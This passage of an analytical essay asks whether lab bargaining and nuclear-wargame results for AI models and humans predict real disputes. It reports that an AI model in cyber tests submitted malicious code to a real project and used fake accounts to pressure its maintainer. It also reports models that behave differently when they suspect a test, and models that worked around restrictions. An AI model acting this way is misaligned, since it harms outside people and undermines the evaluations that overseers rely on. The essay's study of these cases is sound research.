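In a second project, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 nuclear scenarios and asked eight models, one question at a time, what a country should do in each. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the options were not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was deciding and asked every question five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

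In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM respectively. Every model chose nuclear use itself less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These models seem far less aggressive than Payne's, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's 20 out of 21 is a count of games, and the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or attack, 92% of 31-decision games would include at least one (1 − 0.92³¹).

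Comparing single decisions is fairer. At least 268 of the roughly 650 actions in Payne's games, or about 41%, were nuclear in some form, which is still well above the 8% to 23% in the benchmark. However, Payne's figure apparently includes alerts and posturing, which Jensen and colleagues' options did not separate from threats.

GPT-5.2 took part in both projects, so the comparison doesn't involve different versions of the model. In some versions of the crisis scenarios, Jensen and colleagues told the models that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was one possible response. This raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear answers by 4.2 percentage points. In Payne's games, under a deadline, it went from alerts to the edge of all-out war. Pressure made it more aggressive both times, but the size of the first effect could not have predicted the size of the second.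 The two kinds of pressure also differed, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a repeat of the same change would be.

Models also gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis question only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But a defence system would have a nationality, history and doctrine, which players in demand games usually lack.

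Fixed options also leave out most of what negotiators do. On a small sample of questions, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and propose their own. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time offering to cooperate on certain conditions. Such offers could settle a standoff, but neither Payne's list of actions nor the main benchmark allowed them.

### Earlier wargames and ways to calm a model

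Worries about escalation go back to experiments with much older models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. A version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback escalated the most. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

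Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game to see whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They scored each action from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear attack:

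| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The effects are large for such simple changes, but the experiment covers one small model with ten simulations per change, and escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version. The ten simulations without any changes contained about six nuclear actions in total, while the ten with the instruction about de-escalation contained none. With so few simulations, however, the true share of simulations with a nuclear action under that instruction could still be as high as 26%.

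Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely response more often, which helps only if that response doesn't escalate the conflict. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that models differ in this. DeepSeek gave 78% of its nuclear answers to questions that also got non-nuclear answers from it in other runs, so a lower temperature might remove many of its nuclear answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in crises and also chose nuclear use most often, so a lower temperature might only make it recommend the same strikes more reliably.

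The effect of instructions is more likely to carry over from one setting to another. Telling Mistral-7B to think about de-escalation reduced conflict in a wargame, and telling the driving agents to be fair cut their impasse rate from 69% to 0.4%. The effects were in the same direction even though the models, tasks and wording differed. Just asking a model to reflect doesn't seem to be enough, since Payne's models escalated even though they had to assess the situation and predict the other side's move before every action.

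But an instruction to act peacefully may work only if both sides receive it. Impasses were still fairly common between the driving agents when only one was told to be fair, and GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended crises led it to lose every game against a bolder rival. A state that saw its own system lose like that would have a strong reason to remove the instruction.

### Do cooperative models escalate less?

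Three families of models appear in most of these experiments, so the table compares their records. The first column of figures shows how often they cooperated in Affonso's simple games, and the second shows how many of their games ended in war in Chupilkin's experiment. The third shows how often they reached at least 450 in Payne's crises, and the last shows how often they recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study.

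| Family | Cooperated | Attack games ending in war | Crises reaching 450 | Nuclear use recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 70% (larger models) | 32.5% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini | 57% (3 Flash) | 85% | 79% | 1.9% |
| GPT | 23% (GPT-5.3) | 96% | 64% | Below 1.9% |

Of the three model families, those that cooperated more in simple games had fewer wars in Chupilkin's attack game, but the order was reversed in Payne's crises. A port authority or defence ministry that chose the most cooperative family would therefore have picked the worst of the three for Payne's crises.

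With only three families, this could easily be luck. Two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in six, and in exactly the opposite order just as often. The table also mixes versions, and using GPT-5.4 (48%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (36%) in the first column would make the lower two families change places. But one of the mismatches involves a single version, Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated more than half the time in Affonso's games and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war in Payne's.

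Payne sees more consistency in a model's character across settings. In an earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's models cooperated in prisoner's dilemma tournaments even when it hurt them, Google's exploited cooperative opponents, and Anthropic's adapted flexibly. Payne sees striking parallels between this behaviour and how the models acted in the later simulated crises. For OpenAI, the parallel holds only when there is no deadline, and several of the newer OpenAI models in Affonso's study cooperated very little. Parallels are also easy to find afterwards when the description is as broad as "flexible".

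Low demands aren't a dependable sign of restraint either, since Anthropic's models made low demands in Affonso's games but Claude went far up the escalation ladder in Payne's simulated crises. Incentives may explain both results. A player in the demand game who asks for a little less than half will usually get it, while in Payne's crises the bolder side gained ground. A model that just follows the incentives would therefore look meek in the demand game and aggressive in the crises. Incentives can't be the whole explanation for Claude, though, because Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating in final rounds, when betrayal would have brought a higher payoff.

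Models' rankings shifted even within the nuclear benchmark. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that most often recommended no escalation, yet it rejected 69% of arms-control agreements. If a model's answers about crises can't predict its answers about treaties, even though the same experts wrote both sets of questions, its record in games played for points is unlikely to be a better predictor.

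### When real people are on the other side

None of these choices affected anyone outside the experiment. Researchers could safely test whether that matters by having AI agents trade real goods for real owners. The same agents would also need to bargain over the same goods for imaginary owners, so that researchers could compare the results. Distinguishing an impasse rate of 10% from one of 20% would take about 200 bargains of each kind. The stakes would still be much closer to those at the port than to those of the air-defence systems, because when a sale fails, either side rarely loses much more than the sale.

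In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who were not part of the tests. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though nobody was harmed.

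In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the 21% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The model also wasn't bargaining, but the incident is one of the few chances to see whether a model becomes more careful when it could harm real people.

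It apparently did not. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when UK AISI told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

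A model can also be only partly right about what is real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run in which the agent concluded that the website it was using was probably real but still treated the developers on it as part of the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to motivated reasoning, in which a model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue its task.

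Mythos 5's actions differed from its statements, which is a reason for caution about Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, since it records only advice. A model that recommends restraint when asked for an opinion may act differently during a task that restraint would cause it to fail. Payne's games come closer to testing this, because the models had a goal and took actions to reach it.

The known cases are milder in less extreme conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that worked around restrictions or submitted a form on real websites when they should not have. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the actions much less severe than the earlier security incidents.

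Such cases are hard to turn into a rate for real-world misconduct because the right denominator is unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which a company that built security tests had told Claude it was in a simulation, while a faulty set-up connected it to the live internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar events and found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because an automatic filter found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the records, and far fewer would have given the model any reason to attack.

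### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects a test may act differently from one that thinks its choices are real. Early in 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported that models did little better than chance at telling the institute's test transcripts from real use. UK AISI has since said that models' growing awareness of tests is a difficulty for its methods. In the replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models attacked less often because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

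Awareness can distort a failure rate in either direction. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of laboratory encounters and in 10% of real ones:

| Effect of suspicion | Laboratory rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| More careful: fails 5% of the time if it suspects a test, 20% if not | 8% | 18.5% |
| Bolder: fails 20% of the time if it suspects a test, 5% if not | 17% | 6.5% |

A dramatic story about nuclear rivals may lead a model to play a ruthless leader, as it would in fiction, and Mythos 5 was apparently bolder because it took real people for simulated ones. A test that resembles a safety examination may instead produce good behaviour that disappears in real use. Payne's games look more likely to overstate aggression than to understate it, given their rules and the roles the models were assigned. But less dramatic scenarios wouldn't necessarily be more realistic, because a real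 standoff may well include a deadline, a threat to survival and an owner who wants to win.

A demand game over 100 tokens involves nothing dramatic or forbidden, so a model that suspects it is being tested has less reason to dramatise or hide its behaviour. Such suspicion should therefore distort the game's impasse rate less than it distorts wargame results. But the game doesn't show how the model behaves when it does have something to dramatise or hide.

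Suspicion also makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. Suppose an update makes the more careful model in the table better at spotting tests, so that it suspects one in 95% of laboratory encounters instead of 80%, but doesn't change how it behaves when it suspects a test or when it doesn't. Its laboratory failure rate falls from 8% to 5.75%. If it is no more suspicious than before in real encounters, it still fails in 18.5% of them.

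## Have human bargaining experiments matched strikes, lawsuits, markets and wars?

People also behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes an experiment that List ran with sports card dealers. A buyer offered a price, and the dealer chose how good a card to hand over, knowing that untrained buyers could hardly judge the quality. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know that anyone was recording their choices. There, buyers who offered more got cards that were little or no better, unless they could have the card graded and might come back.

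People, unlike AI systems, have a long history of high-stakes disputes to compare with laboratory results. Changes that made agreement more likely in the laboratory have mostly done the same outside it. Impasse rates in the laboratory have not matched those outside, and laboratory rankings of individuals have only weakly predicted their rankings elsewhere.

### Levitt and List against Camerer

Levitt and List argue that people weigh money against the discomfort of doing something that seems wrong. Being watched adds to the discomfort, and small stakes reduce the temptation, so people usually look more generous in a laboratory than they are in a market. In one dictator game, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did so when the experimenters could not tell who had given what.

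We cannot tell from this criticism whether laboratory experiments overstate or understate impasse, because people who care less about fairness will make lower offers, which are more likely to be refused, but will also refuse fewer low offers themselves.

Levitt and List also point out that experimenters control only part of the context, because participants bring the rest with them. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran nearly identical games in 15 small communities around the world. In the ultimatum game, the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who have strong norms of sharing, made generous offers and rejected very few. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, made low offers and often rejected them. The impasse rate therefore depended on customs that the instructions didn't mention.

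The economist Colin Camerer replied that these differences matter less than Levitt and List suggest. He examined six closely matched pairs of laboratory and field studies, along with looser comparisons, and found no replicated case in which laboratory data failed to match the main features of field data. He also argued that an experiment must resemble a particular setting if it is meant to guide policy, but not if it is meant to test a general principle. An experiment used to make forecasts about air-defence systems would need that resemblance.

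*Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) compared laboratory and field results in 12 pairs of studies, selected from about 80 papers, in which researchers had randomly varied something in both settings. Changes with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean exactly the same order, and 0 no relationship).

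That figure is encouraging, but it may be inflated because researchers choose which comparisons to make and publish. Coppock and Green show how this can happen with eight invented pairs of results. The correlation across all eight is only 0.14, but leaving out two raises it to 0.76. The 12 real pairs covered subjects such as donations, bribery and political advertising, and none measured how often bargaining fails.

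List (2026) has since defended laboratory experiments in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, arguing that they measure different quantities from field experiments, so a gap between the two does not show that either is wrong. He cites a project in which researchers used many different designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times as large as the average sampling error. If impasse rates vary as much between designs, the margin of error from a single experiment will greatly understate how wrong its rate could be in other settings, even when the bargainers are human.

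### Ranking people by how they play

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether people who stand out in laboratory games also stand out elsewhere. They recruited 363 people in London to play seven games, including the ultimatum game. On another day, as the participants left the laboratory, a research assistant asked each one for one of five favours, such as carrying boxes, lending a phone or giving to a charity.

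Only one of the 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside them was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. People were fairly consistent from one game to another, with 32 of the 48 correlations between game decisions significant. A ranking can therefore look stable across several laboratory games and still predict little about behaviour outside them.

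The study could have missed weak relationships, because only 44 to 73 people faced each request. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. A 2019 review by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez later combined results from many studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the review's average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14, and that 39.7% of the correlations were significant.

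A correlation of 0.14 would barely help a port authority choose between two human negotiators. If scores in both settings follow a bell curve, the negotiator who ranks higher in the laboratory will also rank higher in the field about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Making a laboratory game more like a real situation improves its predictions, but only for that situation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had students play versions of the dictator game and later sent them past a charity collector. Giving in the game correlated much more strongly with giving to the collector as the game came to include a recipient in real need, money the player had earned, and a face-to-face request. These changes did not help predict who would look up information about volunteering, even though volunteering is also a way to help a charity.

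All this evidence concerns generosity more than impasse. A negotiator's failure rate also depends on the opponent, so it may generalize to other settings even less well than generosity does.

### How often real negotiations fail

Online haggling provides the largest samples. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis, 2020) studied more than 25 million eBay listings that let buyers propose a lower price. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and the rest ended in a later agreement or none. Many people offered or accepted a price halfway between the last two offers, much as laboratory players tend to favor an even split.

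Some of these negotiations presumably failed because no price suited both sides. Bradley Larsen allowed for such cases in a study of wholesale used-car auctions in the United States, where buyer and seller haggle if the bidding does not reach the seller's secret minimum price. He used 270,000 sales attempts to estimate what the cars were worth to each side, and found that the process achieved 80% to 91% of the gains possible under the best possible procedure. Some worthwhile sales evidently failed, but counting every failed sale as waste would have overstated the loss.

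Wage talks and lawsuits resemble a standoff more closely, because both sides lose something while they disagree. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy examined roughly 5,000 contract negotiations between large American employers and unions from 1970 to 1989. Marc Galanter tracked how often US federal civil cases went to trial, and Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated how many cases in two federal courts settled.

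| Encounters counted | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| American union contracts, 1970–89 | A strike | About 10% |
| The same contracts | A strike, or work continuing under an expired contract | About 57% |
| Federal civil cases, 1962 | A trial | 11.5% |
| Federal civil cases, 2002 | A trial | 1.8% |
| Civil cases in two federal courts, 2001–02 | No settlement | About 33% |

The last two rows differ so much because many lawsuits end without a trial or a settlement, for example when a judge dismisses the case. There is a similar gap in wage talks, where the failure rate is 10%, or 57% if continuing to work under an expired contract counts as failure.

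Students in Aberdeen who could bargain freely for two minutes failed to agree 20% of the time. That is about twice the strike rate and 11 times the trial rate of 2002, but about a third of the rate for all contract disputes. If a laboratory rate matched one of these figures, the match would probably be luck. The trial rate also fell by more than four-fifths in 40 years, so no fixed laboratory rate could have matched it throughout.

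### Disputes that never become crises

The problem of counting is even clearer for wars. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) counts every pair of states in every year from 1816 to 1965. The Correlates of War project, which records armed conflict, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Over a similar period, it lists about 2,500 militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The International Crisis Behavior project's narrower list begins in 1918 and includes only cases in which leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting.

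| Encounters counted | Approximate share with a war |
|---|---|
| Every pair of states in every year | 0.04% (85 of 202,778) |
| Militarised disputes | 4% |
| International crises | 20% |

These figures are only roughly comparable because their periods and definitions differ, but the share rises about 500-fold from the first row to the last. By the time leaders recognise a crisis, most of the disputes that were easy to settle have already dropped out. Some crises begin during a war.

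A forecaster needs a row for pairs of states whose interests conflicted, and none of the three rows quite matches that group. The first includes pairs of distant states with nothing to fight over, while the other two leave out disputes that the sides settled before anyone made a threat. Nobody has a complete list of the pairs whose interests conflicted, because a quiet settlement may leave no record.

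In an experiment, the researcher assigns every pair a dispute and sees every result. A laboratory impasse rate is therefore closest to the missing figure, the share of all conflicts of interest that end in failure. A laboratory rate of 20% would not measure the same thing as the similar figure in the last row of the table.

Selection can also make a helpful change look harmful. Suppose 1,000 disputes arise between states, 900 end quietly, and 100 become crises, of which 20 lead to war. The states then install a hotline between their leaders, and 60 of the 100 crises end before anyone outside notices them. Two of those 60 would have led to war:

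| | Without the hotline | With the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visible crises | 100 | 40 |
| Wars | 20 | 18 |
| Wars as a share of disputes | 2% | 1.8% |
| Wars as a share of visible crises | 20% | 45% |

The hotline prevents two wars, but a historian who studied only the visible crises would see the risk of war more than double. An experiment showing that hotlines reduce conflict would be right, even though it would appear to contradict the historical record.

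Lawsuits pose a similar problem. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that cases in which one side is clearly right tend to settle, so the cases that reach trial are unusually closely balanced. Studying only trials would give a misleading picture of disputes in general.

Laboratory experiments can mislead in the opposite way, by forcing people to take part. Kessler and Vesterlund describe research on charity auctions in which even losing bidders pay. These auctions raised more money than other methods in the laboratory but less in the field, where many potential donors chose to stay away. Similarly, an AI logistics agent could avoid a port where a stubborn rival operates, but a test that paired it with that rival would record an impasse.

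### Changes that worked in both settings

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's research on self-serving judgements offers one of the best comparisons between laboratory impasses and real ones. They and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, earning a bonus for accuracy. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Delay cost both sides money, and if they did not settle, the judge's award applied.

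In one experiment, plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 higher than defendants, although both had read the same evidence and had a reason to be accurate. In Fearon's terms, both sides were too optimistic about a fight even though neither had private information.

To test whether the roles caused this bias, the researchers told some people which side they were on only after they had read the documents. The impasse rate was 6% in this group and 28% among people who knew their role from the start. In another experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the rate from 35% to 4%.

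Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang then looked for the same bias in real wage talks. They asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list comparable school districts. The districts the unions listed paid higher average salaries than those the boards listed. Where the average on the union's list was $1,000 higher than on the board's, a strike was about 49% more likely than where the two averages were equal.

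The school survey points in the same direction as the laboratory result, but it is weaker evidence. The union and school board presidents' views were not randomly assigned, so years of bad relations might cause both strikes and one-sided comparisons. Together, the two kinds of evidence are still persuasive, because the experiments show that the bias can cause impasse and the survey shows that it exists among people with real salaries at stake.

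Communication has also reduced bargaining failure in the laboratory and on eBay. In a 2002 laboratory study by Kathleen Valley and colleagues, it helped buyers and sellers with hidden price limits complete more worthwhile trades. In 2016, eBay's German site began letting people attach messages to their offers, at first only on computers. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake, Pettus and Tadelis, 2020) used the difference between computers and phones to estimate the effect. Among people who wrote messages because the new feature allowed it, breakdown fell by 14%, which would lower a failure rate of 50% to 43%.

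The benefit of messages on eBay took time to appear, apparently because regular users had to learn what to write, so a short experiment might have missed it. The result also casts doubt on the idea that messages are useless whenever the two sides have secrets, as Fearon's model implies for its single costless announcement. But a buyer on eBay cannot use a message to threaten an attack, so the result is weak evidence about ultimatums between defence systems.

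The closest match between experiments and wars concerns commitment. In Quek's experiment, war was much less common when a side could not go back on its demand. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires between states after 1946 and found that peace lasted longer when the agreement included measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. Fortna controlled for factors such as how decisively the war had ended and how often the two sides had fought before, because states might adopt such measures mainly when peace is already likely.

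Laboratory and field experiments sometimes give opposite results. Kessler and Vesterlund give the example of Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. These auctions raised less money than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory but more in a field experiment. The results differed because the price fell by about 1% to 2% per second in the laboratory and by about 5% per day in the field. When later experimenters slowed the laboratory clock, Dutch auctions raised more there too.

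Kessler and Vesterlund knew of no evidence that scrutiny, the use of students or other commonly criticized features of laboratory experiments had reversed the direction of an effect. They attributed reversals like this one to experiments that left out an important feature of the real situation. That distinction helps defend laboratory experiments, but it does little to help a forecaster who does not know which feature is missing. Nobody expected the clock to matter, and a standoff between AI systems would differ from a demand game in many other ways.

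### How far the human record applies to AI

Much of the human behaviour that carries over between settings does so because people bring their experience, relationships and customs with them. The card dealers brought years of trading into the laboratory. Union leaders bring old grievances to negotiations and must face their members again afterwards. When Henrich and colleagues asked the Orma of Kenya to contribute to a shared fund, the players recognised the game as a version of *harambee*, a local custom of collecting money for a school or road, and gave generously.

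A language model brings to a negotiation what it learned in training, and its owner supplies most of the rest in instructions. A person has the same habits and debts in a laboratory experiment as in a real dispute, but an owner can quickly give a model new aims.

Models can also bargain in ways that people rarely do. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models from OpenAI and Google as buyers in nine simulated markets. In one negotiation, a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480 for a product, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and agreed. People usually move towards the other side as they haggle, so a human seller might have taken the lower offers as a sign of bad faith and walked away.

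Oh and colleagues report deal rates from 54% to 96%, and the ranking of models changed with the market. In the simplest market, GPT-4o closed 87% of deals and Gemini 1.5 Pro 72%. When buyers could choose among several products and pay in instalments, GPT-4o closed 79% and Gemini 94%. These models are out of date, but their rankings transferred about as poorly as people's, even between two simulations by the same researchers.

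Institutions have also affected how often people fail to reach agreement. Wage talks have mediators and strike funds, courts have rules that encourage settlement, and eBay has ratings that follow a seller from one sale to the next. People developed these arrangements over decades, partly in response to costly failures. AI systems that bargain within them may fail about as rarely as people do, but two AI defence systems might have to resolve a dispute without them.

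Striking teachers lose pay and school board members may lose elections, but an AI negotiator's losses fall on its owner. Past losses also affect which people keep negotiating, whereas owners choose which AI systems negotiate and may not pick the models that agree most often. Levitt and List suggest that people who care strongly about others tend to stay out of financial markets and hire agents who lack that concern. If owners choose AI negotiators similarly, the models in real disputes may be tougher than those in the typical experiment.

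Even a change that has worked on people in both settings may not work on AI models. Listing the weaknesses of their own case helps people because taking a side distorts how they read the evidence. It would help an AI negotiator only if being told to represent one side distorts how the model reads the evidence in a similar way.

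## What would it take to turn a laboratory rate into a forecast?

Researchers could soon find out in the laboratory whether AI negotiators settle more often after listing the weaknesses of their own case. To forecast real disputes from the result, they would also have to say what the laboratory and the real disputes have in common. Statisticians have worked out the conditions that justify such a forecast, and AI bargaining experiments so far meet few of them.

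### Reweighting the laboratory rate

Suppose AI models fail to agree in 2% of symmetric disputes, where both sides have the same fallback and the same costs, and in 30% of asymmetric ones. If 90% of the disputes in a test are symmetric, the test reports an impasse rate of:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

If 80% of the disputes in the outside world are asymmetric, the rate there is:

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%

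The second rate is five times the first, although the models behave identically in both places. Only the mix of disputes has changed.

In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim write this kind of correction as:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over every type z

Here y is the outcome (impasse), x is what the experimenter sets (such as whether agents can exchange messages), and z is the type of dispute. The impasse rate for each type comes from the laboratory, and the share of each type comes from the outside world, marked with a star. The 4.8% test does not meet Manski's strict definition of external validity, which does not allow reweighting by these outside shares, but it still provides most of what a forecaster needs.

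The correction assumes that each type of dispute has the same impasse rate inside and outside the laboratory. Larger losses, a deadline, an unfamiliar opponent or new instructions could each break this assumption. A forecaster who doubts it can use sensitivity analysis, as in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026), to check how much it matters. If asymmetric disputes outside the laboratory could fail from 15% to 60% of the time, the forecast ranges from 12.4% to 48.4%. The share of each type is also uncertain, because many disputes end without leaving a record.

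The types also have to reflect what causes impasse. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a medical trial in which age affects how people respond, but researchers have recorded only language skills, which vary with age. If people in another city learn the language younger, the same language score there will belong to younger people, who may respond differently. Similarly, a researcher might call a dispute between two logistics agents symmetric because their fleets are equally large, even though impasse depends on their fallbacks. Suppose equal fleets always have equal fallbacks in the laboratory, so these disputes fail 2% of the time. At the port, one of the two retailers can use a second harbour in half of the disputes between equal fleets, and that half fails 30% of the time. The failure rate for "symmetric" disputes is then 16% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30%), and reweighting by fleet size will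 miss this.

A different correction is necessary when the experimenter's change affects the type of encounter. Suppose that without messages, agents fail to agree 20% of the time in both settings. With messages, talks turn hostile in 10% of laboratory encounters and 60% of standoffs. Hostile talks fail 50% of the time and other talks 5%:

| | Share of talks that turn hostile | Failure rate with messages | Failure rate without |
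|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10% | 9.5% | 20% |
| Standoff | 60% | 32% | 20% |

Messages halve the failure rate in the laboratory but raise it by more than half in standoffs, so even the direction of the effect does not carry over. A forecaster who knew how often talks turn hostile in standoffs could have predicted this reversal. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the forecaster can estimate this figure by observing real talks, without an experiment, as long as nothing else affects both whether the agents exchange messages and how hostile they become. That condition could easily fail, because existing distrust may make rivals both less willing to exchange messages and more hostile when they do.

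### What has to stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list threats to a result and seldom state the assumptions under which it would carry over. Listing threats looks prudent and avoids the criticism that a stated assumption would invite.

Their alternative is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then mark every part that may work differently in the new setting. Leaving a part unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both settings. Reweighting is justified if researchers have measured a set of factors that the experimenter's change doesn't affect and that account for all the marked differences. The factors account for those differences if a forecaster who knows them would make the same forecast whether the encounter took place in a laboratory or a standoff.

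Some differences between laboratory and real disputes are harmless. If real agents exchange messages more often than laboratory agents, that alone does not change the effect of messages. But if a model decides differently because real cargo is at risk, that difference affects the outcome directly, and reweighting the laboratory results by type of dispute will not correct for it.

The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman sort the possible differences into four dimensions. For AI bargaining they might look like this:

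| Dimension | In the laboratory | Between two defence systems |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A few chosen models, often copies of one | Whichever versions the two states have deployed |
| Treatment | One sentence telling an agent to be fair | The same sentence among pages of military orders |
| Outcome | No agreement on how to divide 100 points | Shots fired, or a patrol that refuses to leave |
| Context | The experimenter enforces every deal | Nobody enforces a withdrawal |

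Whether a feature belongs to population or context depends on the experiment. If some laboratory disputes have a deadline and others do not, a researcher can measure the impasse rate for each group and reweight the two rates. If none has a deadline, the experiment can't show how deadlines affect the impasse rate.

Enforcement is usually in the second position. Suppose laboratory disputes, in which every deal is binding, fail 5% of the time, and 70% of standoffs have no enforcement. If r is the failure rate without enforcement, the forecast is:

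0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × r

The laboratory result is compatible with any value of r from 0% to 100%, so the forecast could be anything from 1.5% to 71.5%. Running more trials with binding deals would not narrow this range. The researcher has to vary enforcement, take a value of r from elsewhere or assume one.

Such assumptions are easy to overlook. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes a medical evaluation that assumed users would give a model all the relevant information in one clear prompt and follow its advice perfectly. A bargaining test similarly assumes that an owner will give complete instructions at the start and honour whatever deal the agent makes.

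Forecasting only the direction of an effect requires less than forecasting a rate. Egami and Hartman recommend deliberately varying the setting and checking whether the effect keeps the same sign. If messages reduce impasse in six different designs, they should also reduce it in a standoff, provided that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest of the six. Six designs that all involve bargaining over groceries would not meet this condition for a standoff between two defence systems that can threaten each other.

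### When the laboratory sees no failures

The failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in a test. Two defence systems with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of reaching agreement in all of 300 simulated disputes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule for surgeons in a similar position. After n cases without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n.

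A rate of 1% is low for one dispute but not for many. Over 100 independent standoffs, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

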